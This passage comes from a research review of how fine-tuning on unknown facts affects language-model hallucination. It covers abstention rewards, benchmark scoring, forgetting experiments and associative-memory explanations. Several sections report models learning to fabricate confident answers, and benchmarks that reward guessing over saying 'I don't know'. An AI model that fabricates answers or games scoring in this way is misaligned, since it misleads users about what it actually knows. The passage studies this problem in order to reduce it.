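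A probe may also be detecting difficult questions instead of gaps in a particular model's knowledge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that early in the reasoning, internal activity adds little beyond question difficulty in predicting which questions a model will get right, though it still helps distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tried to predict one model's weaknesses from other models' internal activity. In one test, this worked nearly as well as using the model's own activity, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.33 against 0.44. Detecting difficulty would help a model abstain on obscure questions, but it wouldn't distinguish the small model above from the large one, which is the difference the labeler can't see.

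The idea that a model's internal assessment can differ from what it says has better support. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) finds that models represent whether a mathematics problem is solvable separately from whether they will say so. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models judged whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The gap between a model's output scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions well (0.887, where 1 is perfect), but the model's answer lost much of this information. Both papers concern logic or mathematics, not recall of facts, and neither shows that SFT caused the separation.

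### The proposed cure

Schulman proposed a division of labor between the two kinds of training. Demonstrations can teach a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, but not when to do so. He thought RL could teach that. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A model whose best answer has a probability *p* of being correct expects to score

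$$p - c(1 - p)$$

The expected score for answering is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3, answering scores better than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 75 percent. A model with 90 percent confidence in Ghent gains 0.6 points on average by giving that answer. At 50 percent confidence, it loses 1 point on average, so abstaining is better.

Because RL scores the model's own answer, the same question and answer key can train one model to answer and another to abstain. The grader needs to know where the painter was born, but not what either model has learned. A recorded demonstration would train both models to write "Ghent".

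RL can reinforce "I don't know" only if the model sometimes writes it. Goldberg suggests starting with some supervised examples of abstention, but warns that the model may then abstain too often. Schulman acknowledged that the reward is also hard to get right. OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two answers was better but not by how much, so it couldn't represent a penalty like the one above. Human raters sometimes lacked the information to check a claim and approved of what sounded right. Long answers are even harder to judge because they may contain a single error among many correct statements.

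Another of Goldberg's readers pointed to evidence against the whole proposal. In OpenAI's InstructGPT study, models trained with SFT hallucinated less than both base models and models that had gone through RL. Someone replied that SFT's advantage over RL appeared only at the largest model size. The study is a poor test of Schulman's argument because it counted hallucinations on tasks such as summarization, where the prompt contains the facts, and because its reward reflected human preferences, with no fixed penalty for errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still describes the effect of RL from human feedback on hallucination as debated.

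Rewards aimed at accuracy have done better. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave models a reward of 1 if everything in an answer was factually correct and 0 otherwise. The models learned to say "I don't know" when they lacked the knowledge, and gave 44.4 percent fewer wrong answers on one set of short questions and 21.7 percent fewer on another. This kind of reward can favor abstaining only if the grader gives "I don't know" a 1 because it contains nothing false. If abstaining scores 0, like a wrong answer, guessing is always at least as good.

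### An account that starts in pre-training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model will produce falsehoods before any labeler has written an answer, even if its training text contains no errors.

Their proof compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as such a judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The researchers test this judge on an equal mix of valid statements and randomly chosen errors. If *e* is the share it gets wrong, the share of errors in what the model itself writes is at least

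$$2e - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |*V*|/|*E*| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is about 0.5 percent. If the judge is wrong 10 percent of the time and δ is zero, at least 19 percent of the model's answers will be errors. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pre-training, because minimizing log loss tends to keep a base model calibrated.

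For facts that follow no pattern, a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Statisticians commonly use the number of facts seen once to estimate how many the sample missed. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of them wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication survives later training because of how models are tested. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This sets *c* to zero, so a guess with even a 1 percent chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed work this way. Benchmark scores affect models indirectly, because developers who tune models to raise their scores, or use the scores to choose between models, will favor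 the ones that guess. "Reward" is more literal here than in SFT, since a correct answer earns points regardless of what any demonstrator wrote.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the test's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, which is the earlier rule solved for the penalty. A threshold of 75 percent requires a penalty of 3, although the paper gives 2. Kalai still divided the problem between pre-training and evaluation in a 2026 lecture at MIT, according to Horokh and Rizzo's notes in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026).

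Schulman and Kalai agree that a model can avoid fabrication by abstaining, and that it will learn to do so only if errors are penalized more than "I don't know". They disagree about what SFT contributes. In Kalai's account, the base model already fabricates, and even if demonstrations matched its knowledge, tests would still score guessing above abstaining. In Schulman's account, demonstrations with answers the model doesn't know teach it to guess or strengthen an existing habit of guessing. Both could be true, since pre-training could leave gaps in a model's knowledge and SFT could teach it to fill them with confident-sounding answers.

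### What the argument predicts

Unlike the proof about base models, Schulman's argument depends on how networks generalize, so only experiments can settle it. It makes several predictions:

- Unknown facts in the fine-tuning data should cause more fabrication than the same number of known facts, and the effect should grow with their share. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied this share and found that wrong answers increased linearly as models learned the unknown examples.
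- The same demonstrations should do more harm to a model that knows less. Schulman predicted this for small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, as in the recipe behind Alpaca, an early imitation model.
- The form of the unknown facts should make little difference. As Kaplan and colleagues point out, an invented city with a realistic name and a place identified by a random code both teach the model to answer without knowledge.
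- Changing the recorded answers to unknown questions should change what the model says when it meets other unknown questions. If labelers write "I don't know" for them, the model should abstain more often. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) develops this idea.
- The additional errors should mostly be fabrications about things the model never knew. A habit of answering doesn't explain why a model would get a question wrong that it answered correctly before, so factual forgetting would need a further explanation.
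- The signal of not knowing should survive fine-tuning even when the model stops acting on it. A probe should still distinguish known from unknown questions, and a little training on when to abstain should restore the link without teaching the model any new facts.

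## What happened when models were fine-tuned on facts they did not know?

If Schulman's argument is right, a model will fabricate more if its fine-tuning data contain facts it doesn't know. To test this, researchers must find out what the base model knows and decide which errors to count. A fine-tuned model may invent an answer to a question the base model could not have answered, or it may fail on a question the base model could have answered correctly. The argument is about the first kind of error, but several of the best-known experiments measured the second.

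### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Zorik Gekhman and colleagues introduced a sorting method called SliCK in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), and Kaplan and colleagues later reused it. SliCK prompts the base model with the same question many times before any fine-tuning. A base model may not answer a bare question, so each prompt begins with four similar questions and their answers. For the painter, these could be about the birthplaces of four other people. For each of ten prompts with different examples, SliCK records one answer built from the most probable token at each step and 16 answers drawn at random, for a total of 170 answers per question.

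| Class | Test | Example | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The top answer is right for all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The top answer is right for some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The top answer is never right, but some random answers are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
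| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

A fact counts as Unknown only if all 160 of the model's random answers are wrong. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being right, there is an 80 percent chance that at least one will be, and the fact will count as known. The model may therefore have merely guessed some WeaklyKnown facts, especially when a question has few plausible answers. The Unknown facts do seem to be unknown, since none of the models fine-tuned on a single class or on the natural mixture answered more than 3.2 percent of such test questions correctly.

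### Lost answers to known questions

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on questions about 12 kinds of facts, such as a place's location. They kept the number of examples fixed and varied the share that was Unknown. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pre-training.

The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples from the data made little difference to accuracy at that point, but they did harm with further training. When they made up half the dataset, accuracy fell from 43.0 percent at the peak to 38.8 percent after 50 passes, by which time the model had learned every example.

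The researchers fitted a simple formula to the results from all their datasets and training lengths:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the size of the dataset, and the other two counts are the known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. The formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy. It predicts that learning the Unknown half of a dataset lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points, which matches the drop from 43.0 to 38.8. On seven kinds of questions absent from the fine-tuning data, the coefficients were 3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones. Learning Unknown facts of one kind, such as where obscure places are, therefore also made the model somewhat worse at answering other kinds of questions, such as who founded a company.

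A model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6 percent of HighlyKnown test questions correctly with early stopping, but only 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the training data. The base model had answered these questions correctly with every prompt, so the errors don't fit the prediction that the harm would mostly be fabrication about things the model never knew. Kaplan and colleagues reinterpret the errors as factual forgetting.

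MaybeKnown facts made the best training examples. A model trained only on them scored 43.6 percent overall, compared with 40.5 percent for one trained only on HighlyKnown facts, which the base model knew best. Nearly all of the advantage came from questions where the base model's answer had varied with the prompt. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to retrieve such facts more reliably.

Even when a model has seen all the facts before, fine-tuning it on rare ones can leave it less accurate than fine-tuning it on common ones. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) first trained a small model on artificial facts, some of which appeared far more often than others. They then fine-tuned it on questions about either the most common or the rarest facts. Training on the common ones gave about 10 percent better accuracy on new questions,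 although the model had seen every fact in pre-training. The gap shrank with longer pre-training, which suggests that it depended on how firmly the model had stored the rare facts.

They found a similar gap in language models with 7 billion parameters. In their most careful comparison, every fine-tuning question had one of three answers: "USA", "soccer" or "actor". Two datasets contained the same kinds of questions and the same answers, but one asked about well-known subjects, such as the occupation of Vanessa Angel, and the other about obscure ones, such as the occupation of Edwin Wallock. On test questions with different answers, the model trained on well-known subjects scored 44.5 percent and the one trained on obscure subjects scored 37.4 percent. The base model, with no examples in its prompt, scored 20.1 percent.

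Ghosal and colleagues explain the gap by what the model attends to. Attention is the part of a network that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction. To predict "actor", the model can use the name or the word "occupation", since "actor" is a common answer to questions about occupations. In a simplified one-layer network, they prove that each training step changes the attention to the name in proportion to

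$$s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}}$$

where *s*_rel measures how well the name predicts the recorded answer and *p*_rel how well the wording of the question does. If the network has stored a lot about Vanessa Angel, the difference is positive and attention to the name grows. If it has stored almost nothing about Edwin Wallock, the difference is negative and attention shifts to the wording. All questions about occupations share that wording, so the shift also affects people whose occupations the network has stored. It can then answer "actor" for a physicist even though the right answer is still in its parameters.

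If this account is right, firmly stored facts should survive the shift and weakly stored ones should not. The results support this. The two fine-tuned models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions but performed differently on the rest. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on obscure subjects also attended less to names.

More recent work invents facts to avoid having to test what a model already knows. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made up people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They continued pre-training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on some of these people and kept the others out. They then fine-tuned a baseline model on questions about all four attributes of people it knew. In each of four variants, the questions about one attribute concerned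 only unknown people. They tested the models on a separate group of people who had appeared in pre-training but not in fine-tuning.

In the variants, accuracy on the attribute with unknown people fell to less than half the baseline's. It fell slightly on the other three attributes and somewhat more on real questions drawn from Wikidata. These drops came after only three passes through the data, a typical length for fine-tuning, so early stopping may protect a model less than Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest. One difference between the studies is that Dang and colleagues made a whole attribute unknown, whereas most of the PaLM datasets mixed known and Unknown facts.

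Dang and colleagues tested such mixing directly. When they replaced 5 to 100 percent of the known people in the questions about one attribute with unknown people, accuracy declined slowly until unknown people dominated, then fell sharply. When they also deleted the remaining known people, even a few unknown ones did severe damage. Some of this damage may have occurred because the model had less practice with that kind of question, although accuracy on the Wikidata questions also fell. The result suggests that a mostly familiar dataset can still harm a model if everything it contains on one subject is new.

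The same study found that attention to people's names weakened and accuracy fell as the share of unknown people rose. This agrees with the attention account, though a correlation doesn't show which change caused the other. The damage also spread from reasoning questions to simple ones. After training on questions such as which field an unknown person's major belongs to, the model became worse at recalling known people's majors. In further tests, the spread depended more on shared words than on shared meaning.

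In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed the process from the start of training in a much smaller model, with 44 million parameters. They trained it on artificial biographies, each with six facts about a person, and measured how well it predicted those facts in sentences it had not seen. The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its accuracy then stalled, and it learned facts about individuals only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

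During the stall, the network was developing the attention patterns it needed to look up a fact by a person's name. When the researchers restarted training with these patterns already in place, the stall disappeared. Fine-tuning the finished model on new people quickly corrupted the associations it had stored about the old ones. This suggests that the stored facts themselves were damaged, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' proof concerns facts that stay intact but no longer reach the output.

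### Invented answers to unknown questions

Zucchet and colleagues also found that fabrication begins before fine-tuning. As soon as their model started to learn facts about individuals, it also made overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data. It would have done better to base those predictions on the general statistics it had learned earlier. But every biography in the training data was about someone from the same fixed group, so nothing in training penalized overconfidence about anyone else. This fits Kalai and colleagues' view that base models already fabricate, but leaves open how fine-tuning changes this.

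Katie Kang and colleagues addressed that question in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They reasoned that a model can't easily learn the separate answers to questions it knows nothing about, but can still lower its loss by learning what such answers usually look like. The best it can do without using the question is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} -\log P(y_i)$$

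Under log loss, this "blind guess" is the distribution of answers among the unfamiliar training questions. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would default to this distribution whenever it was asked an unfamiliar question.

One test used Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter a probability below about 70 percent. In one fine-tuning dataset, the recorded answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In a second, half were B and half were C. The models fine-tuned on these datasets both favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

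A test with TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, is closer to Schulman's concern. Here a question was unfamiliar if the base model got more than 6 of 12 attempts wrong. Kang and colleagues compared three ways of labeling the fine-tuning data:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
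- With the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned regardless of familiarity, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

A model therefore learns to say "I don't know" in the right places only if it has enough examples of the phrase and those examples match what it doesn't know. This is good evidence for the part of Schulman's argument about unknown questions, and for his assumption that the base model has some usable signal of not knowing.

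Gekhman and colleagues got a compatible result when they relabeled the Unknown half of a dataset with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong when the Unknown examples kept their correct answers. Relabeling therefore led to about 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. After 50 passes, accuracy on the questions the model answered was still 61.8 percent.

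### Longer answers

The experiments so far used answers of a few words. A biography contains many claims, and a false one may be invented or may result from the model having lost a fact. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured such errors with FActScore, which splits a text into separate claims and calculates the share that reference documents support.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on biographies of 500 people. The first copy was trained on biographies that the base model wrote when prompted with a few examples. The second was trained on biographies that the base model wrote with relevant documents from a search system, which raised their average FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. Although its training biographies were more accurate, the second copy scored 35.7 after fine-tuning, compared with 37.9 for the first. Both wrote about 13 correct claims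 per biography, but the second made 23.7 false claims and the first made 21.8. The difference is small, but it is in the direction expected from the argument about hidden information.

The effect was larger when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version on general instructions. With five examples in its prompt, the base model scored 53.1 on biographies. It scored 44.7 after training on answers by people and 48.5 after training on its own answers. Training on people's answers made the model's biographies longer, adding an average of 5.8 correct claims and 13.3 false ones. Some of the drop in score may therefore come from learning to give more detail than the model's knowledge could support. The comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of the unknown facts themselves.

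### Changing only the share of known claims

In *Stick to What You Know* (August 2026), Arthur Becker and colleagues came closer to separating them. They started with about 3,500 prompts and answers that volunteers had written for an open dataset, and fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters. They used a stronger model to split each answer into claims and write five questions about every claim that required factual knowledge. The base model answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one.

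About 79 percent of the factual claims counted as known under this test. One unknown claim was that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. This is true, but all ten of the base model's answers gave 27 percent, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. When removing the unknown claims left too little of an answer, the stronger model replaced the answer with a refusal: "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

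In the controlled test, the researchers trained the model on three versions of the data, in which the factual claims in the answers were all known to the model, half known or all unknown. Every version had the same prompts, 1,777 answered examples and 302 refusals. Each trained model then wrote biographies of 500 people.

FActScore, as Becker and colleagues use it, counts a refusal as fully correct. We can take the refusals out of the average by subtracting their perfect scores. For the model trained only on known claims, which scored 69.9 and refused 214 times, this gives

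$$\frac{500 \times 69.9 - 214 \times 100}{500 - 214} \approx 47.4$$

The last three columns of this table come from the same kind of calculation with the published figures:

| Known share of factual claims | Refusals out of 500 | FActScore | FActScore without refusals | Correct claims per biography written | False claims per biography written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 69.9 | 47.4 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
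| 50% | 13 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| 0% | 4 | 38.4 | 37.9 | 7.4 | 11.6 |

Removing the refusals shrinks the gap between the 100 percent and 50 percent models from 31 points to 10, so refusals account for about two thirds of it. The remaining 10 points may not mean that the 100 percent model wrote more accurately about the same people. It probably refused to write about the most obscure ones, which would raise its average on the rest. If the 50 percent model had also refused another 201 people, and about 22 percent of its claims about them had been correct, its average would have risen to 47.4 too. An accuracy that low is quite plausible for obscure people. Comparing the models on only the 286 people whose biographies the 100 percent model wrote would show whether it was more accurate about them.

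The pattern was similar but weaker on WildHalu, a test with questions on 500 people, places and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The three models scored 86.1, 80.4 and 79.5, with 97, 45 and 22 refusals. Without the refusals, the scores were about 82.8, 78.5 and 78.6.

The refusals are the most interesting result, because all three models had trained on the same 302 examples of refusing. The likely explanation is the one Kang and colleagues' experiment supports. Suppose, as a simplification, that the base model has a signal that turns on when it does not know something, and that this signal is on for all 302 refused prompts. If the answered examples contain only known claims, the signal is off for all of them and predicts perfectly when to refuse. Using it lowers the average loss on the choice between answering and refusing from 0.41 nats to zero. If the answered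 examples contain only unknown claims, the signal is on for those too. Refusals then make up 15 percent of the cases where it is on, the same as their share of the whole dataset, so the signal does not help predict them.

The real data are less clear-cut, since 61 percent of the factual claims in the answers that became refusals were known, compared with 82 percent in the other answers. The model trained on unknown claims also refused far less than 15 percent of the time, so it must have used other cues, perhaps that biography requests resemble the prompts that got answers. Still, a separate test supports the explanation. It mixed ordinary questions with ones based on a false premise or an invented concept. The model trained only on known claims best told the two kinds apart, while the other two models refused less reliably and less selectively.

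The number of refusals in the training data also matters. In related runs where the training answers kept only claims the model knew, a model trained on 302 refusals declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies and had a FActScore of 76.4. A model trained on 100 refusals declined 66 and scored 49.7. Good refusal behavior in these experiments thus required both a fair number of refusals and answers that stayed within the model's knowledge.

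Going from 50 to 0 percent known changed little, though it should have done about as much harm as going from 100 to 50 if the number of unknown claims were what mattered. The researchers balanced the claims within each answer, so in the 50 percent version, any answer that kept a known factual claim also kept an unknown one. The share of answers that demonstrated going beyond the model's knowledge therefore rose from zero to nearly all in the first step and could barely rise in the second. This would explain the result if a model learns whether to answer from whole examples, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that. A version in which half of the answers were entirely known and half entirely unknown would test it.

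The training answers also varied in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the 100 percent version and 13.8 and 12.6 in the others. This difference can't easily explain why the 100 percent model made fewer false claims, since longer training answers should encourage more claims of every kind. But it may have hidden some harm in the last step, because the 0 percent model learned from shorter answers and wrote shorter biographies.

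### Limits of the evidence

Most of these models are small by current standards. Becker and colleagues ran their controlled test on one 4-billion-parameter model and one dataset. Gekhman and colleagues also used a single model, partly because sorting their facts into known and unknown took more than 15 million model answers. Dang and colleagues repeated their main experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues used models of up to 70 billion. None of the experiments used a leading model from 2026. Such a model would know more of the facts in any dataset, which should reduce the harm, but its developers may also commission demonstrations from specialists who write about much more obscure subjects.

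The questions are also narrow, nearly all asking for facts about a named person, place or work, where it is fairly clear what knowing the answer means. It is much less clear which parts of a legal argument or a piece of medical advice a base model already knows, and these experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a demonstration of that kind goes beyond what the model knows.

Automatic grading adds further uncertainty. The short-answer tests mostly required an exact match, so "Flanders" and "Madrid" would both count as wrong for the painter's birthplace. In the biographies, AI models split the text into claims and checked them, and Becker and colleagues' checker left out claims that the documents neither confirmed nor refuted. Sorting claims into known and unknown also introduces errors. Of the claims that Becker and colleagues classed as unknown, 19 percent drew no contradicting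 answer. Nine of the base model's ten answers gave 1596 as the year Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania, but they classed that claim as unknown because answers to three of the questions named the wrong city.

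## Do the errors come from copied answering or from damaged memory?

Schulman's argument is about invented answers, but many of the errors in the fine-tuning experiments occurred because the model had lost answers it once knew. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this loss to new facts damaging old ones as the model learns. Their evidence of forgetting is strong, but they count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Their experiments therefore leave out invented answers to questions the model could never answer.

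### Three explanations for the same decline

Kaplan and colleagues first reproduced the drop in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues had found. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy peaked at 93 percent after one or two passes through the data, then fell to 78 percent as the model learned the unknown facts. A model trained only on the known facts ended at about 96 percent. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

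The researchers consider three explanations:

- The model copies the habit of answering, as Schulman argued. The researchers take this to predict similar harm from any unknown facts, whatever the subjects are called.
- The model runs out of room. New facts displace old ones, so the harm should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts.
- Similar entries interfere with each other. A network represents similar subjects in similar ways, so changing its answer for one subject also changes its answers for others like it. The harm should fall mainly on known subjects that resemble the new ones.

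More than one of these explanations could be true. The next experiment varies the number of new facts separately from how similar they are to old ones.

### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. For half of the experiment, they made name-like strings by cutting real place names into tokens and recombining them, so that Bergamo and Pasadena became "Bergadena", and they discarded any result that matched a real place. The other half used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place a real country at random, used the countries about equally often, and always worded the question the same way. The number of places ranged from a thousand to a million.

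The models learned all the new facts in both conditions and still answered at least 90 percent of the known training questions correctly. But on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data, accuracy fell by 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places. With identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale. When the researchers used invented names or codes as answers instead of countries, accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with a million name-like places and by about 4 with a million identifiers, so the kind of answer hardly mattered.

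They then made the contrast gradual by replacing one or two tokens in each name-like string with pieces of identifiers. Each dataset contained 10,000 invented places. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the base model's internal vectors for the invented places matched its vectors for real cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also trained a probe to recognize cities.

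| Invented places | Cosine similarity to real cities | Probe's probability of "city" | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like strings | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Both measures of the base model's representations thus ranked the datasets by how much harm they would do. The cosine is more reliable because the probe gave this ranking only in the network's final layers.

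These results are hard to explain by a lack of storage capacity, because a million identifiers need about as much storage as a million names. If there are about 200 countries, recording which one a place belongs to takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million such facts take under 8 million bits, which is little for a network with 1.5 billion parameters. Storage might still matter in a model that was nearly full.

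The case against copied answering also has a gap, because a copied habit can depend on a cue. Every identifier begins with "Loc_", and no real place name does, so a model could learn to answer without knowledge only when it sees that prefix and treat real places as before. Training on identifiers would then do little harm even if copied answering causes the errors. The graded test makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it, since a name with two garbled tokens also looks unlike a real one.

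### Why a fact about Bergadena moves Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity with a simple associative memory. Each subject *x* has a key *k_x*, the vector that represents it inside the network, and each answer *y* has a direction *u_y*. The memory is a matrix *W* that links the keys to the answers. The score of answer *y* for subject *x* is

$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose it now trains on a new subject *j* whose answer is *a*. With log loss and a learning rate of η, one training step changes the memory by

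$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar{u})\,k_j^{\top}$$

Here *ū* is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The step raises the recorded answer, lowers whatever the model had expected, and shrinks to nothing as the model becomes certain. To find out what the step does to a known subject *h*, we apply the changed memory to that subject's key:

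$$u_y^{\top}\, \Delta W\, k_h = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \,\langle k_j,\, k_h\rangle$$

The angle brackets are inner products. If the keys have length 1, the right-hand bracket is the cosine similarity between the two subjects' keys. This overlap determines how much of the change made for *j* also reaches *h*.

Suppose that for Milan, Italy's score is 2 points above Greece's. The model then learns that Bergadena is in Greece, which raises Greece's score by 3 points relative to Italy's for Bergadena. With an overlap of 0.71, the same change moves Milan's scores 2.1 points toward Greece, so the model now puts Milan in Greece. No training example mentions Milan, so training doesn't correct this mistake. If the new place instead has an identifier with an overlap of 0.45, Milan's scores move by only 1.4 points and Italy stays ahead.

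With many new places in random countries, the pushes partly cancel. The researchers derive that the typical size of what remains grows with the square root of

$$S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \langle k_j, k_h \rangle^2$$

where *M* is the number of new facts. A known fact is more likely to survive if its answer started with a large lead. This agrees with the finding that MaybeKnown facts suffered more than HighlyKnown ones. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on them fell from about 64 to 43 percent.

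The formula ranks the four datasets of 10,000 places correctly, but it can fail when the number of places also changes. With the measured cosines, the square root of *S_h* is about 71 for 10,000 names and 450 for a million identifiers, so the identifiers should have done far more harm. Instead, they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. The researchers describe their model as qualitative and acknowledge that their data violate some of its assumptions. For example, the derivation assumes that no two new facts share an answer, but each country was the answer for thousands of the million invented places.

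Shared answers may even explain the mismatch. If every identifier overlaps with Milan by the same amount and all countries are equally common, the pushes toward Greece, Italy and the other countries nearly cancel, however many identifiers there are. The harmful overlap would then be only what Milan shares with Bergadena but not with new places in general, and the raw cosine would overstate the harmful overlap for identifiers.

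Measurements inside the network also point to interference. At a middle layer, the researchers tracked how far the vectors for known subjects drifted (1 minus the cosine between the old and new vectors). Drift reached about 5 percent during the first pass in every condition, apparently because the model was learning the question format. It stayed there with identifiers but rose to about 11 percent with name-like places. It also stayed near 5 percent when the model learned the name-like places under self-distillation, which penalizes changes in the model's predictions and greatly reduced the forgetting. The drift is separate evidence, not a test of the formula, because the derivation assumes that the keys don't move.

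### Has the model lost the facts or lost access to them?

"Damaged memory" may overstate what interference does. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small transformer facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled only group B's. Recall of group A collapsed, partly returned as training continued, and then slowly declined. Nobody from group A had reappeared in the data, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse.

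Palit and colleagues reproduce this sequence in an associative memory where all the keys share a common component. If the new answers all lie in one region, each update pushes every old fact toward that region. This hides group A's answers but preserves most of the differences between its facts. Normalization, a standard step that rescales a network's internal activity to a fixed size, later reverses the push, because the growing common part obscures the details that training needs to tell the new people apart. Meanwhile, smaller changes to individual facts accumulate and cause lasting loss.

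Subtracting the common push eliminated the collapse in the transformer. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update also restored old facts. But when the new answers were spread over both groups' regions, the transformer showed only the slow decline. The experiment with invented places resembles this case because the places' countries were evenly spread, so some of the memory loss there is probably real.

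Kaplan and colleagues found that the cosines between pairs of known subjects changed by about 0.07 on average during ordinary SFT and by 0.02 under self-distillation. They conclude that the known subjects moved relative to one another and not just together. But a shared shift also changes these cosines. If two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are both shifted by a third vector of length 0.3, perpendicular to each, then each drifts by about 4 percent and the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.08. A better test would be to subtract any shared shift from the fine-tuned model and ask it about Milan again.

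Dang and colleagues provide more evidence that facts can survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model on questions about people it didn't know, followed by questions about people it did know, which made up the last 20 percent of the data. Its accuracy on a separate group of known people came close to that of a model trained only on known people. The final questions could not have retaught those facts because they were about different people. The model's attention to people's names also recovered, as one would expect if it had stopped using names to look up facts it still stored.

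Their account is hard to reconcile with the result for identifiers. When Dang and colleagues trained on unknown facts in one reasoning task, performance fell by 17 to 19 percent on variants with similar wording and by 6 to 7 percent on those with different wording. Yet the identifiers did almost no harm even though they appeared in exactly the same question as real places, so shared wording can't be enough by itself to cause the damage.

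The length of training may explain part of the difference. The models in the invented-place experiment learned the countries of all million codes, which they couldn't have done without attending to the codes. Dang and colleagues usually stopped after three passes, when a model may have learned mainly to rely on the rest of the question. A model can also forget without weaker attention. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns changed little while their model lost old facts, and they reproduced the main pattern of forgetting in a tiny network without attention.

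### Answers the model never had

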